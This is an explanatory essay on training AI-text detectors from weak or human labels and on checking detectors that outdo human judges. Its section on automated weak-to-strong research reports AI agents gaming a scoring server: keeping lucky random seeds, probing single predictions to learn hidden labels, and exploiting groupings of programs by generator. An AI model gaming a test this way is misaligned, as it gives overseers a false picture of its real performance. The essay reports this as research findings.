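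Anyone can measure how much a detector disagrees with readers (its misfit) without knowing who wrote the texts. This disagreement can safely be treated as improvement only if the detector could have expressed the right answer. A detector that uses only the length of a text will also disagree with readers, and it may be less accurate than they are.

### When the student copies the teacher

Burns's students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping each run when its accuracy peaked would have given a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end. But finding that peak requires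 correct labels, which a developer relying on a weak supervisor doesn't have.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit any labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models. In a preliminary test, errors that were harder to imitate led to better students. The confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

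Human readers may be easier for a detector to imitate than small models are. Burns and colleagues warn that models trained on human writing may become very good at predicting what people think, and may then reproduce human judgements when trained on them. Many of the rules readers use to identify machine text are also simple. A language model can easily recognise a fancy word or a grammatical slip, so it can learn to label text as machine-written on that basis. Jakesch's classifiers showed that readers' verdicts are predictable enough for a model to learn.

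A common remedy for a weak supervisor's errors is to keep only the labels it was confident about. Burns's team found that keeping the most confident 5% to 20% of labels helped when the supervisor was right about 60% of the time, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Ordinary readers' accuracy falls in the range where filtering helped. But Burns's small models were well calibrated, meaning that higher confidence went with higher accuracy, whereas Russell's non-experts were confident and still at chance, so filtering by their confidence would mostly select for self-assured readers.

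Failures can also be hard for the supervisor to notice. Jin and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which strong models behaved as intended on cases the weak supervisor understood, but not on cases beyond its knowledge. Similarly, a detector might learn to agree with readers about crude machine text but remain unreliable on polished text. Readers who spot-checked it could confirm that it was right about the crude text but couldn't judge its answers on the polished text.

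### Weak critics and weighted labels

In a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jin's team instead has the weak model comment on the strong model's answer to a question. The strong model then revises its answer. The comment need not contain the right answer, and might only point out that the reasoning leaves out a condition.

On a test of 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model alone solved 40% and the strong model alone solved 71.7%. With the weak model's comments, the strong model solved 75%, or two more problems. Its accuracy also rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions.

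Some of the last gain may come from the chance to revise, regardless of the comment's content. Jin and colleagues also tried deliberately bad comments, choosing ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one when the data contained any. Strong models given these comments still scored 68.3% on the instructions test, compared with 61.6% without revision. A comparison with a strong model that revised its answer without any comment would have separated the effect of revising from the effect of the comment.

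The team then used the comments to train the model to give, without a comment, the answers it would have given with one. This raised average accuracy on the instructions test from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training.

The method still needs correct answers, because it keeps a comment only if the comment is relevant and the revised answer is right. In detection, a provenance label would normally supply the correct answer, and a developer who has that label can train on it directly. A critic also has nothing to criticise if the detector outputs only a score. A reader's remark that every person quoted in an article sounds the same could help only a detector that takes such remarks as input.

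*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) keeps the weak model as a labeller but also uses its confidence. In one test, a model with half a billion parameters learned from 30% of the human judgements about answers on four internet forums, then guided the training of models 14 and 28 times its size. When a separate preference model compared the resulting answers with a baseline's, the new method won 56.6% of the time on average, the best alternative way of using weak labels won 55.8%, and human labels won 53.9%. The gap between the two weak-label methods is small, and the new one scored lower in at least two of the eight comparisons. Human labels scored lowest, although that result depends on the preference model used as the judge.

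### Automated research into weak-to-strong training

The highest reported PGR comes from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a student trained on a weak model's judgments of which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, running for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

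The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that had the correct labels and returned a PGR each time, an advantage that no weak supervisor can offer. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some learned the correct label for an item by changing that single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task, but even agents that search honestly can overfit to the test if they can check their scores without limit.

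Tests on new data are more informative. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one method in Anthropic's production system on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Performance improved by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached only 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale.

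Several of the agents' methods could be tried on a detector. One, with a PGR of 0.75, scores each example by how well its weak label matches those of its nearest neighbours in the strong model's internal representations, then trains the model on the top-scoring half. Applied to readers' labels, this method would discard verdicts that conflict with most verdicts on similar texts, which should remove many careless errors. But like co-teaching, it would keep the mistakes that most readers share, because similar texts would carry the same wrong label.

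One of the disqualified tricks is also relevant to detection. The coding task used programs written by various language models. An agent grouped the programs by the model that wrote them, apparently by finding traces of each model without needing labels, and then exploited the fact that some groups contained more correct programs. Code isn't prose, but this suggests that a network may separate texts by origin before anyone labels them.

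In a follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude trained models to do better on public tests of failures such as deception and flattery. The follow-up builds on the earlier project but isn't a new test of weak supervisors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) states that its results apply to tasks that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure, and may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Detection can be measured this way when texts have provenance labels, so agents could search for ways to train detectors on weak labels. They would need a second test set whose scores they never saw during the search.

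### From smaller generators to larger ones

A detector can also train on text from weaker generators than those it will eventually face, because generators improve. Pu and colleagues tested this with the detectors they had trained on text from 13 language models. They measured how much accuracy a detector lost on one generator's text by training on another's. For example, if a detector trained on GPT-4 text scored 94% on GPT-4 text and one trained on GPT-3 text scored 90%, the loss would be 4 points. A negative loss means the detector trained on the other generator did better.

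| Pair of generators | News, trained on smaller and tested on larger | News, the reverse | Reviews, trained on smaller and tested on larger | Reviews, the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B | −1.1 | 1.2 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | 0.0 | 2.2 | −2.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | −4.4 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

In all eight comparisons, training on the smaller generator and testing on the larger one reduced performance less than the reverse. Each test set had about 1,000 texts, so chance could easily account for a point or so in any one figure, but the direction is consistent. Pu and colleagues suspect that smaller generators leave a wider range of traces, which include most of those that larger generators leave. A detector trained on the smaller generator would then already have seen most of the traces in the larger one's text.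 Training on the larger generator and testing on the smaller one worked less well for news and reviews, but they don't report the same for their third collection, Wikipedia.

This only loosely resembles Burns's experiment, because all the labels were provenance labels. The results show that a detector can extend what it learned from one generator to a more capable one, but not that it can overcome wrong labels.

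It is unclear whether the pattern holds for recent generators. The newest in Pu's study was GPT-4, and most of the others only continued a text and were not trained to follow instructions. Pangram's poor result on GPT 5.4 in Ren's test shows that transfer to a new model can fail badly, but a new release may differ from its predecessors in far more than size. A direct test would repeat the comparison in both directions with two sizes of the same current model, trained on the same data.

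### An experiment with human supervisors

It is also unclear whether anyone has trained a detector on ordinary readers' labels and tested it against the texts' true origins. Burns and colleagues suggested that future work have people label examples outside their expertise. Detection would suit this well, since most readers are poor at it and the correct labels are available.

The researchers collect matched pairs of human and machine texts of known origin and set some aside as a test set. They then train the same network several times on the rest, changing only the labels.

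| Source of the labels | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary readers | Whether a detector can outperform poor human judges |
| Expert annotators | Whether good judges can replace a record |
| Provenance | The ceiling |
| Provenance, with random errors at the ordinary readers' rate | How well the detector could do if readers' mistakes followed no pattern |

The last row is the most useful addition to Burns's design. Suppose ordinary readers are right 55% of the time, the ceiling is 95%, a detector trained on readers' labels reaches 70%, and one trained on labels with random errors reaches 90%. The PGR is 0.38 with readers' labels and 0.88 with random errors. Both sets of labels are equally accurate, so the 20-point difference between the detectors would come from the patterns in readers' mistakes. For a fair comparison, researchers should match the random error rate to readers'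 error rate separately for human and machine texts, because readers often favor one answer.

The number of labels matters as much as their source. If mistakes are random, 10,000 labels from readers who are right 55% of the time carry about as much information as 100 correct ones. A poor result with 10,000 labels might mean only that there were too few. Training on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels would show whether accuracy keeps rising, as it should if the mistakes are random, or levels off well below the ceiling. At the 25 cents per passage that Clark's team paid, 100,000 labels would cost $25,000.

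Having experts label 10,000 texts at $2 per text would cost $20,000. Spreading the texts among five experts would be better than giving them all to one. One of Russell's experts took informal writing as a sign of a human author, and a detector trained only on that person's labels could learn the same rule. If each of the five labels a random fifth of the texts and the other four are right about informal machine texts, 80% of the labels on those texts will be correct. The detector would then score those texts at about 0.8 and flag them at a threshold of 0.5.

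The readers should also judge a sample of the hidden test texts, since calculating the PGR requires their accuracy on the same material as the detector's. Decisions such as when to stop training should rely only on the labels each detector was trained on, so that the correct labels don't leak into runs meant to do without them. For the same reason, each finished detector should be scored on the hidden set only once.

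Besides accuracy, the researchers should report AUROC and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, because a detector with low accuracy may still rank texts well and need only a new threshold. They should also report results separately for the texts that most readers got wrong. If the detector trained on readers' labels is right about most of those, it has learned something its supervisors did not know. If it beats the readers only on texts where they were inconsistent, it has done little more than average their opinions.

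## Can other AI models judge, or help people judge?

People can ask a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT or Claude whether a machine wrote a text, but for years this worked badly. *AI Has an Eye for AI*, a blog post by n8programs, recounts a Washington Post report about a Texas A&M professor who gave several students zeros because ChatGPT's replies named it as the author of their papers. A language model has no record of the texts it has produced for other people, so it can only judge by how the writing reads, and early models were no better at this than most readers.

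The newest models are far better at judging whether a text is machine-written. Developers could use them to label texts of unknown origin, and readers could use them for help with their own judgments.

### How language models became detectors

n8programs took 100 passages from a public Pangram dataset, half of them human-written and half machine-written counterparts, and asked a series of models for a one-word verdict on each. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time. Three models from spring and summer 2025 scored between 62% and 71%, and by early 2026 the newest GPT and Claude models were above 90%.

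GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52% to 85% when the prompt included four human and four machine texts with their labels. n8programs concludes that the older models were intelligent enough but had seen too little machine writing in training. The improvement resembles what Burns's team hoped for, that a few labels might draw out a distinction the model already represents. GPT-4 can't have learned much about prose from eight examples, which changed none of its weights, but it may have learned something about the dataset, because the examples came from the same source as the test passages.

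Weaker models' answers can also depend on how the question is worded. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of many detectors, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a language model had generated the text, but asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether a human had written it. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time, whatever the text, would flag 80% of human texts as machine-written under the first wording and 20% under the second. The benchmark's prompt for GPT-4o-mini, which asked for scores from 0 to 10 on seven dimensions, mentioned that machine-written text is very common. That statement alone might have raised the scores.

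### Seventy-two models and one prompt

In November 2026, Desai's team published the largest comparison of language models with trained detectors. They tested 72 models from 13 companies, released over a little more than two years. Each model received one document and the same prompt, with no web access, tools or reference texts. The team instructed the model to list the important features of the text, with an exact quotation for each, and to explain whether it pointed to a person or a machine. The model then weighed the evidence and estimated the machine's share of the prose and of the ideas, each from 0 to 1.

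Ten of the models judged documents from 24 public benchmarks, including essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and academic writing. The main comparison used the 36,427 documents for which all the models gave an answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, matching Pangram 4.1, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. Pangram's false positive rate was zero, a difference of one document. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Carbon.

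All 72 models also judged a sample of 860 documents, and the results show how quickly models improved. The sample contained four kinds of text, because the prose and the ideas could each have come from a person or a machine. The percentages below weight each kind equally, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Year | Accuracy on prose | Accuracy on ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 55% | 54% |
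| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 75% | 80% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 2026 | 83% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 94% | 97% |

These models don't seem to have needed training as detectors. Across the 61 models with a score on a general index of capabilities, detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with that score. Desai and colleagues think exposure to machine text also played a part, and cite an estimate that machines wrote 31% of the better-quality web text from August 2026. More capable models are usually newer and have seen more machine text, so the correlation can't separate the effect of capability from that of exposure. GPT-4 improved when given eight examples, which favours exposure.

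A second evaluation had a similar result. In September 2026, the AI testing company Vals AI published *Has the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?*, which used private writing samples that are unlikely to be in the models' training data. According to Desai and colleagues, it found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors on machine-written prose.

Pangram is connected to two of these three tests. It paid for n8programs's use of the models, and its chief executive suggested the project. One of Desai's co-authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram and co-wrote its technical reports, and the company gave the team credits. Another co-author works at Google DeepMind, which makes Carbon. Pangram probably would not have wanted the main result, that a general-purpose model matches its product. The connection matters more where the study uses Pangram's verdicts as ground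 truth.

### Where the models go wrong

On the 860-document sample, the leading models were nearly perfect on human prose and recognised about 96% to 99% of fully machine-written texts. Their accuracy fell to between 77% and 81% when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, rewritten or polished the prose. A model had edited some of those texts only very lightly, so another definition could reasonably count them as human. n8programs describes a similar result from a small test by Adam Kucharski, who asked GPT-5.5 to "improve" ten of his own stories. Only five verdicts changed from human to machine.

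Models that judge the source of prose about equally well can differ widely in judging the source of ideas. When a person had written a story in their own words from a machine's ideas, Fable 5.2 recognised the source of the ideas in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. Their results on prose were within about a percentage point of each other. A developer using them to label the source of ideas would get very different training data from each, and testing them only on prose would not reveal the difference.

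Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are less accurate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called about 14% of the fully human documents in the sample machine-written. Developers would benefit from a better open-weight judge, because a downloaded model stays the same as long as they keep the file, while a company can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

The public benchmarks might have been in the models' training data, so the team also tested the models on 1,000 news articles published after all of them were released. Nobody had a record of who wrote the articles, so the team used Pangram's labels as the reference. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles.

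Agreement with Pangram gives only a rough idea of a model's accuracy. Suppose Pangram is right about 97% of the articles and a model agrees with it on 95%. If the model avoids all of Pangram's mistakes, Pangram is wrong in 3 of the 5 percentage points of disagreement, and the model is wrong in the other 2. If the model repeats all of Pangram's mistakes, it is wrong about those 3% of articles and also about the 5% where the two disagree. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 92% to 98%, depending on how many mistakes the two share.

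### Labels from a language model

The obvious use for such a model is to label texts that have no provenance. Sol's judgements cost $27 per 1,000 documents, less than 3 cents each. A million would cost $27,000, compared with $10 million for the majority vote of five experts at the rates Russell's team paid. (Pangram's standard price for the same documents would be about $376 per 1,000.)

The model could also remove machine-written text from the pools of human text that developers search for a detector's mistakes. In the earlier example of a contaminated pool, a very accurate detector flagged 200 human documents and 950 machine ones, so 83% of the flagged documents had the wrong label. Sending all 1,150 to a language model would cost about $31. If the model recognised 97% of the machine texts, fewer than 30 would remain, about 12% of the documents kept.

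This assumes that the language model accepts all 200 human documents. But they are in the pile because they look machine-written to the detector, and some may look that way to the language model too. A false positive rate of 0.01% on ordinary documents doesn't measure how often the language model would wrongly reject documents like these. If it rejected half of them, the developer would lose 100 of the 200 examples that the search was meant to find.

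n8programs's second experiment gives an idea of how far different models make the same mistakes. It used passages that had fooled one model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, twice, with 763 from each class. If models' mistakes were unrelated, these passages would be no harder for other models than a random selection. The leading models scored about 95% on the random selection. On the passages that had fooled Qwen, GPT-5.5 was right 87% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 73%. Some passages evidently mislead models from different companies, though GPT-5.5 still got most of Qwen's mistakes right.

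Adding eight examples of each class to the prompt, labelled by provenance, removed most of the mistakes and raised GPT-5.5 to 96% and Sonnet 4.6 to 94%. The best performer, GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, still wrongly flagged 4.6% of the human passages, about 35 of the 763. n8programs considers that far too many to justify accusing anyone.

Trained detectors may also share blind spots. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors on human texts from before ChatGPT and on texts that language models had written to imitate the same authors. The Decoder reports that the detectors missed at most 0.7% of ordinary machine text. For scientific texts, when the models had first read five of an author's passages, each detector missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed only about 2% of the imitations,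 and using several detectors to label such texts would be very useful. If they missed the same imitations, that figure could be as high as 24%, and using several would barely help.

A detector trained on a language model's labels will learn any systematic mistakes in them, just as it would from readers' guesses. If the model regularly labels lightly edited machine text as human, so will the detector. Testing the detector against the same model's labels would hide the problem, because the two would agree on the texts they both got wrong.

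Using a language model as a supervisor reduces the number of provenance labels a developer needs, but the developer still needs some to test the model first, preferably on texts from the same sources as those it will label. A few hundred labels could be enough to estimate its accuracy on student essays, for example, or to show whether it tends to flag one kind of writer. They would be too few to confirm a false positive rate of 0.01%, and recent human text with a trustworthy record of its origin is scarce.

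The models can sometimes name the generator too, which would help a developer find gaps in the training data. Desai's team generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models and asked other models to identify the source. Fable 5.2 named the right company for nearly all texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from eight other companies. It attributed almost every text by Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output. A developer relying on these labels could mistake the Kimi text in a web collection for Claude's.

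### Are the explanations true?

Unlike Pangram, a language model can give reasons for its verdicts. Desai's team found that writing out the reasons made the verdicts more accurate. When the prompt asked for explanations, Sol's accuracy at judging where the ideas came from rose by more than ten percentage points on texts in which a machine had written up a person's ideas.

The models' reasons also agree with earlier research on machine writing. The models treat hedged claims as a sign of machine prose, openly stated morals as a sign of machine ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. When two models judged the same text, they mostly cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, though they agreed less about which piece was decisive. This consistency makes the explanations look less arbitrary, but it is also a reason to expect models that rely on the same features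 to misjudge the same texts.

Even if a model's stated reason is plausible, it may not be what produced the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was written before language models existed. This argument is weak because a machine can also mention 2015, and an old text may have been edited recently. On human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when it used this argument.

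To test whether dates were misleading the models, Desai's team changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon each changed at most four verdicts on prose and four on ideas, no more than when the same prompt was run again, so the date seldom decided their verdicts. Opus 5.5 may have mentioned dates mostly when other features had already made the text look human. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, changed 29 of its verdicts on ideas from human to machine, and one from machine to human.

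A reader who spotted the flaw in the date argument would be right to reject that argument, but the flaw doesn't show that the verdict is wrong if the verdict never depended on the argument. To find out what the verdict does depend on, someone has to change the text and run the model again, as Desai's team did with the years.

### Colouring the words

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced a tool that helps readers judge whether a machine wrote a text but leaves the decision to them. At each position in the text, a language model ranks all possible next words by probability. The tool then colours the word that actually appears green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. In "She poured herself a cup of coffee", the word "coffee" would be green, whereas "gravel" in the same position would be purple.

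People use surprising words fairly often, while generators in 2019 usually chose words that a language model would rank as most likely. A page almost entirely in green, the colour marking those likely words, was therefore suspicious. With the colours, readers' accuracy at recognising machine text rose from 54% to 72%.

If mistakes are random, this improvement cuts the number of labels needed to match one correct label from about 156 at 54% accuracy to about five at 72%. However, the colours may also make the mistakes less random. Readers who all see the same green page are likely to make the same error about a person who writes in predictable words, such as someone writing in a second language. Without the colours, their errors would vary more, and a majority vote could remove more of them.

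The tool measured how predictable the text was and left the reader to judge whether it made sense. Its developers pointed out that a generator could evade detection by deliberately choosing unlikely words, but this would make the text less coherent, which a reader might notice. Today's generators rarely write nonsense, so readers have less to contribute.

GLTR's developers saw that the tool has another weakness when text continues a hidden opening passage. If the opening was about gravel, "a cup of gravel" might be an obvious continuation, but a tool given only the continuation would colour "gravel" purple, marking it as unlikely. Almost all chatbot text now has a hidden opening, which is the user's request. GLTR's improvement from 54% to 72% shows that assistance can work, but it is poor evidence of how much the same colours would help today.

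### Following a detector's advice

A program that gives readers a verdict creates a different risk, that they will follow it even when it is wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance, and average accuracy can hide it. Suppose readers judge 1,000 texts with help from a detector that is right about 950 of them. If adding an explanation makes readers more willing to follow the detector, their average accuracy can rise even though they accept more of its 50 wrong verdicts.

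| | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers accept a correct verdict | 760 of 950 | 912 of 950 |
| Readers reject a wrong verdict | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Readers are right overall | 785 of 1,000 | 917 of 1,000 |

In this imaginary case, the explanation raises the readers' accuracy from about 79% to 92%, but they catch five of the detector's mistakes instead of 25. The explanation would look like a success in a study that reported only average accuracy. The readers are also still less accurate than the detector alone, because they reject 38 of its correct verdicts.

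When an accurate detector and an ordinary reader disagree, the detector is usually right. Even an expert should usually defer to the detector. If the expert is right 91% of the time, the detector is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the detector is right in about two thirds of their disagreements. To justify overriding the detector, a reader needs stronger evidence than an impression, such as a draft of the essay or knowledge that the detector handles that kind of text badly.

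If readers accept nearly all of the detector's verdicts, their labels mostly copy its output. Training the detector on those labels would reinforce what it already does, at $2 per text, while the dataset would appear to have human supervision. A developer who wants the readers' own judgments should record their verdicts both before and after they see any advice.

Desai's team compared explanations with one another and with earlier research, which doesn't measure whether the explanations improve a reader's judgement. Testing that would require showing people correct and incorrect verdicts, with and without explanations, and reporting results for the two kinds of verdict separately, as in the table. The incorrect verdicts would have to be mistakes the detector really made, because reversing correct verdicts at random would produce advice that contradicts the obvious evidence in the text and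 that readers could reject too easily.

### Critique and debate

Scalable oversight usually gives the judge more than a verdict. A critique points out a flaw in an answer and, like the weak critics' comments in Jin's experiments, can help without containing the right answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which made the better case. Both methods require a judge who can check parts of an argument, even if they can't solve the whole problem.

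For a text of unknown origin, one model would argue that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did. Some kinds of claims in their arguments would be much easier to check than others.

| Claim | What a judge would need to check it |
|---|---|
| The article contains this sentence | The article |
| The scientist it quotes doesn't exist | A web search |
| Machines use this phrase more often than people do | Many texts of known origin |
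| A machine therefore wrote the article | A record of how someone produced it |

Even easily confirmed evidence can mislead a judge who doesn't know what it means. The stories that Desai's team used included one about a lantern and a firefly, which a person had written from a machine's ideas. Fable 5.2 estimated that a machine had supplied 90% of the ideas, citing the stock moral at the end, but only 10% of the prose, citing slips such as "mistook greatness with size". Both verdicts were right. Any reader can confirm that the phrase is in the story and isn't idiomatic English. But many untrained readers believe that machines make more grammatical mistakes than people, so the phrase could persuade them that a machine wrote the prose.

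True claims can also support a false conclusion, as happened when Desai's team asked models to name the people behind anonymous peer reviews. The team extracted checkable facts from four models' explanations of 2,000 reviews, and Gemini 4 Argon, with access to web search, found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 it assessed. Over the full collection of about 15,000 reviews, the same four models named the right reviewer only 5% to 49% of the time. A judge who checked every fact and found it correct would still often have accepted the wrong name. (Argon was also one of the four models, so the check on the facts wasn't fully independent.)

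A debate about authorship would have the same difficulty, because most texts have some features typical of people and some typical of machines. Both debaters could argue their side using only true statements, so the judge would need to know how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose an essay contains a kind of slip found in 15% of human essays and 3% of machine essays, which is evidence of 5 to 1 for a person. The essay also lists things in threes, as 20% of human essays and 40% of machine essays do, which is evidence of 2 to 1 for a machine. If the two features are independent and both origins were equally likely at the start, the odds are 5 to 2 for a person, or a probability of about 71%.

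The other debater now adds that the essay uses grand vocabulary and ends on a neat moral, each of which favors a machine by 2 to 1. Multiplying all the odds gives 5 to 8 for a human author, a probability of 38%. But if lists of three, grand vocabulary and neat morals always occur together, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the probability is still 71%. A good opponent would point this out. The judge could check the objection by counting how often the features appear together in texts of known origin, but not by reading the essay more closely.

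Debate could therefore break an impression about authorship into smaller claims about frequencies, which people can check against texts of known origin. But a simple statistical program can combine those frequencies faster and more consistently than a person can, and a trained detector does something similar with many more features. A human judge has more to offer when the arguments lead to evidence outside the text, such as a cited source that doesn't exist, an earlier draft, or an interview with the author.

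It is unclear whether anyone has tested human judges on a debate about a text's authorship. Such a test should compare them with judges who see only a detector's score. If the detector is right 95% of the time, judges who accept its verdict without seeing the debate will also be right 95% of the time.

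## How can anyone check a detector that outperforms its human judges?

Suppose a panel of readers is right about 90% of texts, and someone uses its verdicts to grade a detector that is right about 95%. If their errors are independent, both are right about 85.5% of the texts and both are wrong about 0.5%, so they agree on 86%, which is the detector's grade. A perfect detector would get 90%, and one that copied the panel's verdicts would get 100%.

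A grader who knows the panel's accuracy can correct for this. If a is the panel's accuracy and s is the detector's grade, the detector's true accuracy is

d = (s − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

With s = 0.86 and a = 0.90, this gives 0.95. But the correction also assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the panel's. A detector that is right about 91% of texts, and wrong only where the panel is also wrong, disagrees with the panel on 1% of texts. Its grade is 99%, far above the more accurate detector's 86%, and the formula puts its accuracy at an impossible 111%.

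Three judges with independent errors can be graded without any correct labels, if each is equally accurate on human and machine texts. For each pair of judges, take the share of texts on which they agree, double it and subtract 1. Call the results c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃. The first judge's accuracy a₁ then satisfies

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

If three judges make mistakes independently, and the first and second agree on 86% of texts, the first and third on 77%, and the second and third on 74%, then the first judge is right 95% of the time. If the first two share some mistakes and therefore agree on 92%, the same calculation overestimates the first judge's accuracy at 98.6%. Detectors that share mistakes can therefore all look more accurate than they are.

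Some researchers now grade people against a detector. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. The officers' AUROC against GPTZero's labels was 0.70, but nobody had a record of who wrote the essays. If an officer was right about an essay and GPTZero was wrong, the disagreement counted against the officer. GPTZero probably made few such mistakes, but the design could not have shown that the officers were more accurate than GPTZero.

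Testers can rank detectors that are more accurate than people by using records of whether a person or a machine wrote each text, provided they hide those records from the developer until the detector has judged the texts. They cannot rank such detectors using human verdicts.

### What a provenance test measures

A provenance test measures how often a detector is wrong about texts from particular generators, prompts and human sources, but it doesn't show that the detector responds to the writing itself. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a classifier given only the name of each text's source reached a median AUROC of 1.0 on a collection of 1,882 Russian documents. A detector could pass a test on such a collection by recognising the source, then fail at a school where every essay arrives through the same website.

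The same study held the generator and the topic fixed and changed only the wording of the task. Three of the four machine-likeness scores moved in one direction and the fourth, from a language model acting as judge, moved in the other, although every text was still machine-written. The scores evidently depend partly on what the generator was asked to write.

### New topics, prompts and generators

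The biggest gap in a provenance test is that it doesn't cover text unlike the test collection. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. They trained a plain RoBERTa detector, with no special additions, on four benchmarks and compared it with the specialised detectors from earlier work on each one. On peer reviews written by GPT-4o, the plain detector caught essentially all the machine texts at a 0.1% false positive rate, while the specialised one caught 63.5%. On the other three benchmarks, the plain detector was about as good as its rival or better. Earlier papers had made their detectors look stronger by comparing them with an old detector that had never trained on the same data.

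They then tested each plain detector on the other benchmarks. The table gives the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (ten kinds of text) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (five kinds of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
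| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

A detector can fail this way and still have a high AUROC. The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.92 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the machine texts there.

The figures in the table are optimistic because they assume the tester sets a new threshold using human texts from the new benchmark. Shen and colleagues also trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth. With new thresholds, the detectors caught an average of 58.8% of machine texts. But they gave 60.4% of human texts a score of at least 0.95, so a user who kept an ordinary threshold would have wrongly flagged most of them. Shen and colleagues raised the average catch rate to 69.0% by giving the detector ten labelled human texts and ten labelled machine texts of the new kind, and combining its scores with the original detector's. A small local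 set of provenance labels therefore helps, but it doesn't bring performance up to the level reached on familiar text.

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) tested detectors by changing one condition at a time. They trained a separate detector for each of the 168 combinations of seven language models, six prompt styles and four kinds of text, and repeated this with a second base network. The detectors were almost perfect under the conditions they had trained on. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when the training or test prompts gave the generator three human-written examples to learn from. It fell furthest when the kind of text changed. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts averaged as little as 57% on news, barely better than guessing, while those trained on product reviews or answers to questions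 did better.

Xia and colleagues also checked whether 80 features of the writing, such as verb tense and pronouns, could explain the drops in accuracy. When the generator changed, the frequency of the past tense correlated with accuracy (0.42) for one of the base networks. When the kind of text changed, no single feature had a significant correlation with accuracy after they corrected for testing so many. Testers can't yet predict from a few such features whether a detector will work on a new kind of text, so they have to try the detector on that text.

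Generators also change over time. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and then expanded them into a new one. Detectors trained and tested on the same model's rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Detectors trained only on rewrites by a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of a newer model's rewrites in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two cases, they caught 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

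The failures came suddenly, so good results on a series of models are weak evidence of how a detector will do on the next one. Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI models also failed on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. An updated detector therefore needs testing on old generators as well as new ones.

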